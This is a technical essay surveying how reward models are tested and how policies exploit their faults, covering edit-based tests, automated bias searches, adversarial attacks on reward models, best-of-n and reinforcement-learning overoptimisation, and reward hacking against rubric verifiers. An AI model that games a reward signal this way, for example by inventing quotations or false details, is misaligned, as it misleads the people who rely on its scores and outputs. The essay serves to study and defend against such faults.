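Several of the printed edits change more than one quality. One proposed explanation for the scores is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer the question directly before giving context. The question is "Why can cattle fly?", and the weaker response says confusingly that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. The editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. This edit made the response more direct, but it also added a clear and correct answer, which the response had lacked. In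 the stronger response, which was already correct, the editor only moved the answer towards the end and reworded it slightly, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. This second edit is better evidence about directness because it changed less else.

In another example, the proposed reason is that the reward model gives a response a higher score if it asks which type of wave the user means. The editor added this question to a weak response by replacing an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, and the score rose by about 2.5. Deleting the clarifying question from a good response, with nothing else changed, lowered the score by only 0.3. The two changes aren't directly comparable, since a weak response may have more to gain, but removing the irrelevant question could account for much of the larger change.

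He and colleagues had two language models rate rewrites from 50 pairs, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10 for making the intended change and preserving the rest. However, one of these models had also written the edits, and no people rated them. A judge that looks for changed words may also miss the problem in the cattle example, where a tiny edit added a sentence that changed two qualities at once.

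Training can make this worse. The explainer was trained on reasons that had passed the same kind of test, including any that passed because the edit also improved something else. It may therefore have learned to generate reasons that tend to produce beneficial edits, as well as reasons that describe the reward model accurately. The final evaluation used a different rewriting model than training did, which guards against one rewriter's quirks but not against tendencies the two share.

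A tester can narrow down the cause of a failure by repeating the edit with several rewriters, as some automated searches for reward-model biases do, or by comparing the edit with a paraphrase of the same size. If a reason fails with every rewriter and the edits seem to change only the intended quality, the reason is probably wrong. If the results differ between rewriters, the tester has to read the edits.

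## A hand-built test covers little of what can be written

Careful editing can show whether a reward model favours ordered steps, but only if someone thinks to test for that. One leading reward model scored many responses higher when an editor put three spaces between words instead of one. None of the attribute lists described so far would have led a tester to check the spacing.

### What a list of phenomena can cover

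It is tempting to blame the sheer number of possible responses. Reward models read text as tokens, and a model built on Llama 3, a family of open language models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them. The number of different responses exactly 100 tokens long is therefore

$$128{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{511}$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even ten sensible choices for each token would give $10^{100}$ responses. The same arithmetic applies to film reviews, though, and contrast sets are still useful there.

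Film reviews are easier to test because designers can write down what decides the label. Gardner and colleagues advise starting from such a list. For grammatical parsing, theirs includes which word a phrase attaches to and what an "and" joins (whether "old men and women" means the women are old too). For sentiment, a list might include negation, sarcasm and star ratings. Other details, such as the director's name, should not change the label, so they suit invariance tests.

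Even these lists have gaps. Gardner and colleagues don't expect experts to think of everything, and researchers found the link between "sleeping" and contradiction in SNLI by looking at the data, not from a theory of inference. A classifier's possible mistakes are as open-ended as a reward model's, but its designers can at least say what ought to count toward the label.

For a reward model, nobody can write that list, because almost any property of a response makes it better or worse for some prompt. Suppose a tester lists $k$ attributes. A small edit changes the score by roughly

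$$\Delta r \approx \sum_{j \le k} w_j \Delta_j + \sum_{j > k} w_j \Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is how much the edit changes attribute $j$ and $w_j$ is how much the reward model values it. Tests built from the list measure the weights in the first sum and leave those in the second unknown. The tester can't assume that the unlisted weights should be zero, as they should be for a director's name. Interactions make the list longer still, since 15 attributes already form 105 pairs.

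Existing lists of attributes are short and overlap a good deal. Jiang and colleagues used 15 attributes and Bharadwaj and colleagues used five. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. These come from earlier studies, which is a sensible way to check for known faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still distort the scores of five strong reward models, despite earlier attempts to fix this. They also found two new problems that a list copied from earlier papers would have missed: a bias towards the style of particular language models and a sensitivity to the order of answers.

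### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a reward model passes all of 1,000 tests. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1 - p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 misjudged responses in a million. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need three million tests without a failure.

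The bound also applies only to responses drawn in the same way as the tests, and a hand-built set isn't a random sample of what language models write. The tests may not be independent either. If the 1,000 tests are ten similar edits to each of 100 responses, and edits to the same response tend to pass or fail together, the set may provide little more information than 100 independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 3%.

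*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero adverse effects. An edit-based test compares two scores for one intended change, so it does not record faults unrelated to that change.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial solution to the problem of volume. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given harmful behaviour from a language model. They then forecast the risk at up to a thousand times the volume tested, based on how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The method handles rare behaviours, but only those that someone has already named.

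### Searching for biases automatically

An alternative to writing a longer list is to have a program propose the attributes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a bias as something that a reward model likes and a judge dislikes. Let $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ be two versions of a response to prompt $x$, with and without attribute $A$. The two measures are

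$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big], \qquad J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x, y_{A=1}, y_{A=0})\big]$$

where $J$ on the right is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. An attribute counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, so the search can't find a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Flattery might be one, given how often AI judges preferred it in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

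The search ran separately on 20 topics, such as workplace emails, dreams and conspiracy theories, with prompts written by language models. It had four stages:

- Six open language models answered the prompts and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model read the scored answers and suggested attributes that were more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions didn't mention biases, so that it wouldn't just repeat the well-known ones.
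- A rewriter, GPT-5 mini, added each attribute to existing responses, which gave estimates of $R(A)$ and $J(A)$. The program kept the candidates with the best combinations of a high $R(A)$ and a low $J(A)$.
- A language model proposed four variations on each survivor, and the program tested those in turn. It repeated this over several rounds.
- The remaining candidates faced new prompts and three rewriters from different companies. The researchers then removed duplicates and anything that people wouldn't mind.

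The search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. For 10 of the 17, the reward model's preference and the judge's opposite preference were both statistically significant on a final set of unseen prompts with at least two of the three rewriters.

Four of the seven rejected candidates failed because the reward model's preference was too uncertain. In all four, the effect was largest with GPT-5 mini, the only rewriter used during the search. Long, multi-sentence bullets in lists of TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini wrote them, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two rewriters. The search had probably adapted in part to how GPT-5 mini rewrites text, which is why the extra rewriters were needed.

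Some of the 10 survivors may also have other explanations. One survivor is advising a person who believes a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Adding this advice raised the score by 2.5 to 3.2 points, though the judge usually preferred the response without it. In two of the three published examples, the original response is little more than "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds the advice as another sentence. The reward model may score a bare refusal higher when almost any sentence is added to it. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would help show whether the advice itself raises the score.

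Another surviving attribute shows a clearer fault. For questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured responses containing an invented quotation from a named official. The search found only this special case, but Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and wrote a more general attribute themselves, subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the false version in only 16% of pairs.

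He and colleagues used their trained explainer for a similar purpose. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six suspected biases in another reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", so they are easier to turn into edits.

### How the search arrived at triple spaces

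The preference for triple spaces came out of prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on political events and politicians. Wang and colleagues traced its ancestry through the rounds:

| Round | Attribute | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
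| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A typo in one of the sampled responses prompted the first suggestion. The reward model correctly penalized typos and doubled words. These candidates probably survived because the program selected for a low $J(A)$ as well as a high $R(A)$, and the judge rated them very poorly. A variation on them, triple spaces, did raise the score. On the final test, triple spaces added between 1.0 and 1.3 points with every rewriter, and the judge preferred them in 2% of pairs.

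None of the ordinary responses checked had triple spaces, so comparing existing responses could not have revealed this. The search also depended on luck, since it might never have tested spacing without that one typo. Separately, Wang and colleagues gave a reward model artificial biases and tested whether the first stage would suggest them. The first stage did best when a fair share of the sampled responses had the relevant attribute and a fair share lacked it. The search can only find rare attributes later, as variations on other attributes.

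With the total number of candidates fixed at 320, five rounds of variation found stronger biases than proposing them all at once, though the researchers ran each version only once. The 13 topics that produced nothing may be free of serious biases, or the search may have missed those biases. Wang and colleagues think it is unlikely to have missed any that are both obvious and widespread.

### The same edit on different prompts

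After finding the bias, the researchers tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. These are some of the results:

| Topic of the prompts | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| The assistant's own consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political events and politicians | +1.39 |
| Everyday how-to guides | +0.25 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 |
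| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 |

The average change was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven. If we weight all 20 equally, the average is only 0.07. A tester who thought to try triple spaces on an even mixture of topics would probably have concluded that spacing doesn't affect this reward model's scores.

The effect of lists also depends on the prompts. Across 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, turning a response into a list changed its score by 0.02 on average, with a margin of error of 0.14. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30. That increase may be reasonable, since people following instructions often want a list, but a report of the effect is incomplete unless it describes the prompts.

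This problem is milder for a contrast set of film reviews, because all its items belong to one task. A general-purpose reward model has to judge emails, code, poems and advice, so each attribute on a tester's list needs checking on each kind of request. Even 15 attributes and 20 kinds of request give 300 effects to estimate.

### Using the reward model's own scores

Wang and colleagues looked for faults that they could describe in words. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, by Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), drops that requirement and looks directly for misjudged responses. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model's scores to steer a language model as it writes. To find good responses with unfairly low scores, it steers a model trained to write good responses towards wording that the reward model scores poorly. To find bad responses with high scores, it steers a model trained on flipped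 preferences towards wording that the reward model scores highly.

A failure is a preference flip as Jiang and colleagues defined it, such as $r(x, y'_+) < r(x, y_-)$, with the added condition that the response people preferred must still be the better one, since otherwise the flip would not be an error.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random rewrites and with the attribute-based edits of Jiang and colleagues. All three methods found bad responses that the reward model scored too high, and REFORM had no clear advantage there. The two alternatives did poorly at finding good responses that the model scored too low, but REFORM found those as well.

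They then used the failures for training. For the 5% of training pairs that the reward model found easiest, they generated new versions of both responses, kept the ones it misjudged and added them to the training data with the correct preference. The new reward models generally held up better when testers padded responses or repeated or misspelled harmful words. Capital letters were a slight exception. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be chance.

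The method relies on the new responses being as good or bad as intended, and language models, not people, checked this. One published example refuses to help with a cyberattack but is full of misspellings and random capitals. It counts as good because refusing is the right decision, but some readers would give it a slightly lower score for the errors. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds failures without explaining them, and that no such search could generate every possible failure.

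### Scoring every one-token answer

Complete coverage is possible for single-token responses to one prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 scores for each model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one based on Gemma, Google's family of open models.

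The models' scores differed considerably, even between two models from the same developer. One scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the other scored "freedom" and "opportunity" there. The first gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second gave many of its lowest to fragments of computer code. Both also scored words for some minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses in harmlessness data, which could train a reward model to penalise the words themselves.

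They also found that scores distinguished more finely between positive words when the question asked for the best thing, and between negative words when it asked for the worst. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, but in only two after the researchers allowed for how positive each word was. The evidence for a general bias towards common words is therefore mixed.

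Even a complete set of scores doesn't show which ranking is correct. The researchers therefore compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked the term about 6,600th on average. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

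The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), scored words from psychologists' lists on 54 versions of the question. Compared with reward models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any preference training. A tester making edits to length, tone or formatting would have little reason to look for this difference.

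Exhaustive coverage quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and about two quadrillion three-token answers. The researchers also searched for longer answers with extreme scores, but not exhaustively.

### The cost of searching against one model

A search guided by the reward model's scores finds far more failures than small edits do. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write bad responses that a target reward model scores highly. In a controlled comparison, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. An attack succeeded if its response scored above average with the target but near the very bottom with the larger model. The trained language model succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Two older methods, which replace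 words with synonyms or change a text's style, never succeeded, even with 50 attempts per prompt. Those methods were designed to fool classifiers, so the comparison was somewhat uneven, but it suggests that small edits to ordinary responses miss many failures.

However, such a search finds the faults of only one model. The designers of contrast sets kept models out of the editing process for this reason. Bukharin and colleagues' method partly builds in this restriction, because the model writing the responses gets a higher reward when a second reward model gives its response a low score. Faults that both reward models share bring little reward, so the search tends to miss them. A benchmark made from one model's failures would also be unfair, since that model would look worse than models whose faults nobody had searched for.

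Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the training data, retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, but a different one might still succeed.

*UNMASK* (2026) avoids the dependence on one model by searching the preference data. It found that apologetic refusals very strongly predicted which response counts as correct in RewardBench 2's safety questions. A reward model could use this as a shortcut, but someone still has to test whether a given model does.

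A tester could combine the two approaches by searching one reward model for suspicious attributes, writing a fixed set of edits for each attribute, and running the same set on other models. Gardner and colleagues allow a similar step, where testers look at a model's outputs on a few early edits to decide which phenomena deserve attention. The fixed set would be fair to all the models, but it would cover only the attributes the search found. A developer about to train a policy on one reward model has reason to search that model directly for faults specific to it, because the training is a search against the same model.

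## What changes when a policy searches for high scores

A sentiment classifier that misclassifies one review in 10,000 will make about one mistake in the next 10,000. A reward model's mistakes can become far more common, because its scores determine which responses a developer keeps or a policy learns to write.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to search for high scores is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the starting policy $\pi_0$, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

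The response chosen by best-of-$n$ falls below the 99th percentile of scores only if all $n$ responses do, which has probability $0.99^n$. At $n = 64$ that is 53%, so 47% of the chosen responses come from the top 1%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks for reward models average over the whole range of scores, while best-of-$n$ depends almost entirely on the top $1/n$.

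The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over the new policy's responses, the same quantity that the InstructGPT developers penalised. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given one. For a single random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

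$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy can give just two answers, each half the time, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time. The divergence then never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ becomes, while the formula gives 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. The formula is nearly exact when no single response is likely to turn up twice among the $n$ samples, which is usually true of long free-form answers.

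The bound applies to the overall change in the policy, but the probability of a single response can rise by a factor of up to $n$, because each of the $n$ samples is another chance for it to appear.

### One fault in 10,000

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses contains an invented quotation, and the reward model badly overscores these responses. A tester who checks 1,000 responses from the same policy has a $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90.5%, chance of finding no invented quotations.

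The developer then uses best-of-n on 10,000 prompts:

| $n$ | Bound on KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the fault is among the samples | Prompts affected, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | about 6,300 |

At $n = 1{,}000$, the samples include the faulty response for about 950 prompts, and best-of-n returns it whenever it outscores the other 999. If it does so half the time, users see about 475 invented quotations, compared with about one without selection.

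The same arithmetic shows when a fault is too rare to matter. Gui and colleagues consider two reward models that differ only in the true quality of the responses in their top share $\delta$ of scores. They prove that the average quality under best-of-n can differ by at most $1 - (1 - \delta)^n$ times the full range of quality. For this fault and $n = 16$, the maximum difference is 0.16% of the range.

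Their results on real data are also fairly reassuring. Across 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, quality rarely fell as $n$ grew, and all the failures were in code generation. But nobody can tell from 32 responses what would happen at $n = 1{,}000$, and Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of responses tested.

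### Reinforcement learning raises the rate itself

Best-of-n samples from the same policy for every prompt, so the underlying rate of the fault stays at one in 10,000. Reinforcement learning updates the policy after each batch of scored responses, and the updated policy generates the next batch.

The invented quotations will turn up about ten times in the first 100,000 responses. Each time, the update makes them and similar responses a little more likely, so they appear more often in later batches and the algorithm reinforces them more often.

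The optimal policy under the InstructGPT penalty weights each response by $\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$. If faulty responses score 5 and all others score 0, the odds of a faulty response rise by a factor of $e^{5/\beta}$. A fault that started in 0.01% of responses would then appear in 1.5% of them with $\beta = 1$, and in 69% with $\beta = 0.5$.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether errors become more common during training. Their reward came from a language model, the verifier, which checked each response against a list of criteria written for the prompt. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check whether the response really met the criteria that the verifier had newly credited.

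With GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Part of this rise may occur because the policy runs out of real improvements while the verifier keeps making random errors. But the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

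A stronger verifier did much better. The share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end. Before training, this verifier had agreed with the stronger models on 92% of criteria, compared with 83% (medicine) and 76% (science) for GPT-4o-mini, so the static check correctly indicated the safer choice in this case.

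Even so, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained policy's responses, while judges without them preferred the starting model's. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Deleting a required item from a response would not have revealed this problem, because it came from what the criteria left out.

### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true quality of a response. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs.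 They then searched for responses with high proxy scores, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - bd), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d)$$

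where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. At $d = a/b$ the whole gain has gone. This is twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence, of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

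Larger proxy models and more preference data both led to higher gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Using a gold model in place of people probably made the problem look smaller, because any error that the gold and proxy models shared would have left no gap between their scores. The experiment also excluded the mistakes people make when they judge responses.

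### Measurements from 2026

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$.

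This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is very slow. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 25%. They also derived a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$:

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. A plain $\log M$ fitted some of the results about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

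*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when a policy trains on lists of criteria. On a medical benchmark unlike the training questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error alone does not necessarily make quality fall as scores rise. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, 2 points above the mean in true quality. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

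Gao and colleagues instead attributed the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra text stops helping.

The size of the largest errors also matters. Gui and colleagues worked out what happens as $n$ grows without limit, assuming that true quality has a maximum and that errors are independent of it:

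- With normally distributed errors, average quality approaches the maximum.
- With somewhat more frequent large errors, as in the Laplace distribution, quality levels off below the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, quality eventually returns to the average of an unselected response. The highest scores then reveal almost nothing except which responses had the largest errors.

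If errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones, even normal errors can make best-of-n perform worse than random choice. In one simulation with this kind of failure, the scores still put 83% of pairs in the right order.

### Low average error, bad policy

A developer might hope that a small enough average error would rule such failures out. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward model, and measure the mean squared error on the starting policy's responses to one prompt:

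$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(\hat r(x, y) - r^*(x, y))^2\big]$$

If a different policy $\pi$ writes the responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big|\hat r - r^*\big| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The factor $C$ is 1 for the starting policy and grows as the new policy concentrates on responses the starting policy rarely writes. Suppose the reward model is off by a full point on one response that $\pi_0$ writes once in 10,000 times, and is right about everything else. Then $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.0001. But a policy that always writes that response has $C = 10{,}000$, so its average error is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.0001}$, or one full point.

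Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that no method of choosing responses avoids this problem in the worst case. Fix a prompt, a starting policy, a method and a number $C^*$, which must be at least 16 and no larger than the greatest $C$ that any policy can reach. Then there is a true reward and a reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$ for which the method does worse than some policy with $C \le C^*$, by at least

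$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C^* = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, the loss is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem only proves that such a case exists, so an actual reward model with the same average error may do much better. The loss is measured against a better policy, so it can come from missing rare excellent responses as well as from choosing bad ones.

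Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can do well with a suitable $n$ but gets worse once $n$ is too large. Their alternative algorithm discounts high scores for responses the starting policy rarely generates. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while that of the alternative did not decline.

Edited versions of ordinary responses can help estimate $\varepsilon^2$ but not how large $C$ will become, which depends on the responses the policy ends up producing as it searches for high scores.

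### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still barely change the policy. Correct preference flips therefore don't guarantee a good policy, even without the ranking errors discussed so far.

Suppose a policy usually writes one of three responses, and the reward model scores the best at 0.002, the middle one at 0.001 and the worst at 0. This reward model would pass any test that checks only the order. But with a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises the probability of the best response relative to the worst by only about 2%, since $e^{0.002/0.1} \approx 1.02$.

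Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would solve the problem in this example, and developers often rescale scores similarly. Rescaling helps less when the reward model separates sensible answers from gibberish but gives all the sensible ones nearly the same score. A trained policy rarely writes gibberish, so the score differences between its answers are too small for it to learn much from.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting $V$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. Accuracy places no lower limit on $V$, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily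 slow. Training with a model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can be fast if the model gives a very high score to one good response.

The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate models also assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, unlike a real language model. Experiments with ordinary training still gave similar results. The researchers compressed the differences between a gold reward model's scores without changing their order. A policy trained on these compressed scores improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that were roughly 60% to 75% accurate.

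After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the deliberately flattened one, so the negative correlation doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, less accurate reward models tend to reach their limit sooner, and true reward can then decline.

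The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, the best reward model varied by language model.

### How well static tests predict trained policies

There is strong evidence that a good static benchmark can still help a developer choose a reward model for modest best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models with each model's results in best-of-16 sampling on mathematics, coding, factual questions and other tasks. The correlation was 0.87, so benchmark scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation in results.

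Predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning was harder. The same researchers trained policies on 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they were built on a different base model or trained on different prompts than the policy.

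Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled comparison. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward a policy achieved when optimized against the copy. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

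Accuracy was also more informative for PPO when each test pair combined one of the best available responses with a mediocre one, and for best-of-n when it combined a mediocre response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes the policy more strongly, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks very good responses. Surprisingly, drawing the test responses from the policy that would later be trained brought no consistent benefit.

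*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports the most favourable result for reinforcement learning, with its benchmark correlating at 0.77 with human preferences between the trained policies. Accuracy was among the best predictors, and a reward model's worst results may predict more than its average. By contrast, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research on reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. On validation tests, these models beat those that give only an answer, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained on them.

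These studies mostly compare separately written responses, so their correlations don't apply directly to minimal edits. They suggest that a static test is better at ruling out poor reward models than at choosing between good ones.

### Spam filters also face opponents

Classifiers can also influence their inputs. Spammers rewrite messages until some get through, so a spam filter ends up receiving more of the messages it misclassifies. A fixed contrast set would therefore be a poor guarantee for a spam filter too.

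This objection refutes any claim that reward models are unique. The important distinction is whether a model's inputs change in response to its output. But a policy in training usually gets much better feedback than a spammer. A spammer may learn only that a message was blocked, while the training algorithm receives a score for every response and can use a small increase long before the score crosses a threshold.

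Gao and colleagues distinguish ordinary overoptimisation from active manipulation of the reward model by the policy. True quality fell in their 2022 experiments even though they didn't think their models were capable of such manipulation. They expected more capable systems to become able to do it, and warned that their formulas might then stop working.

Updating the reward model as the policy changes helps reduce overoptimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the problem to a reward model that is trained on the starting policy's responses but scores those of a policy that keeps changing. Its method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the current policy's output. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new human labels.

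Retraining with fresh human feedback should help as well. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises the final gold score by $bd\log k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round helps less. Each new reward model may have new faults, so testers would have to repeat their edits on it.

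### Limits on drift from the starting policy

Another objection is that developers limit the search by using a small $n$, stopping training early or penalising KL divergence. If the policy stays close to its starting point, tests on the starting policy's responses should remain informative.

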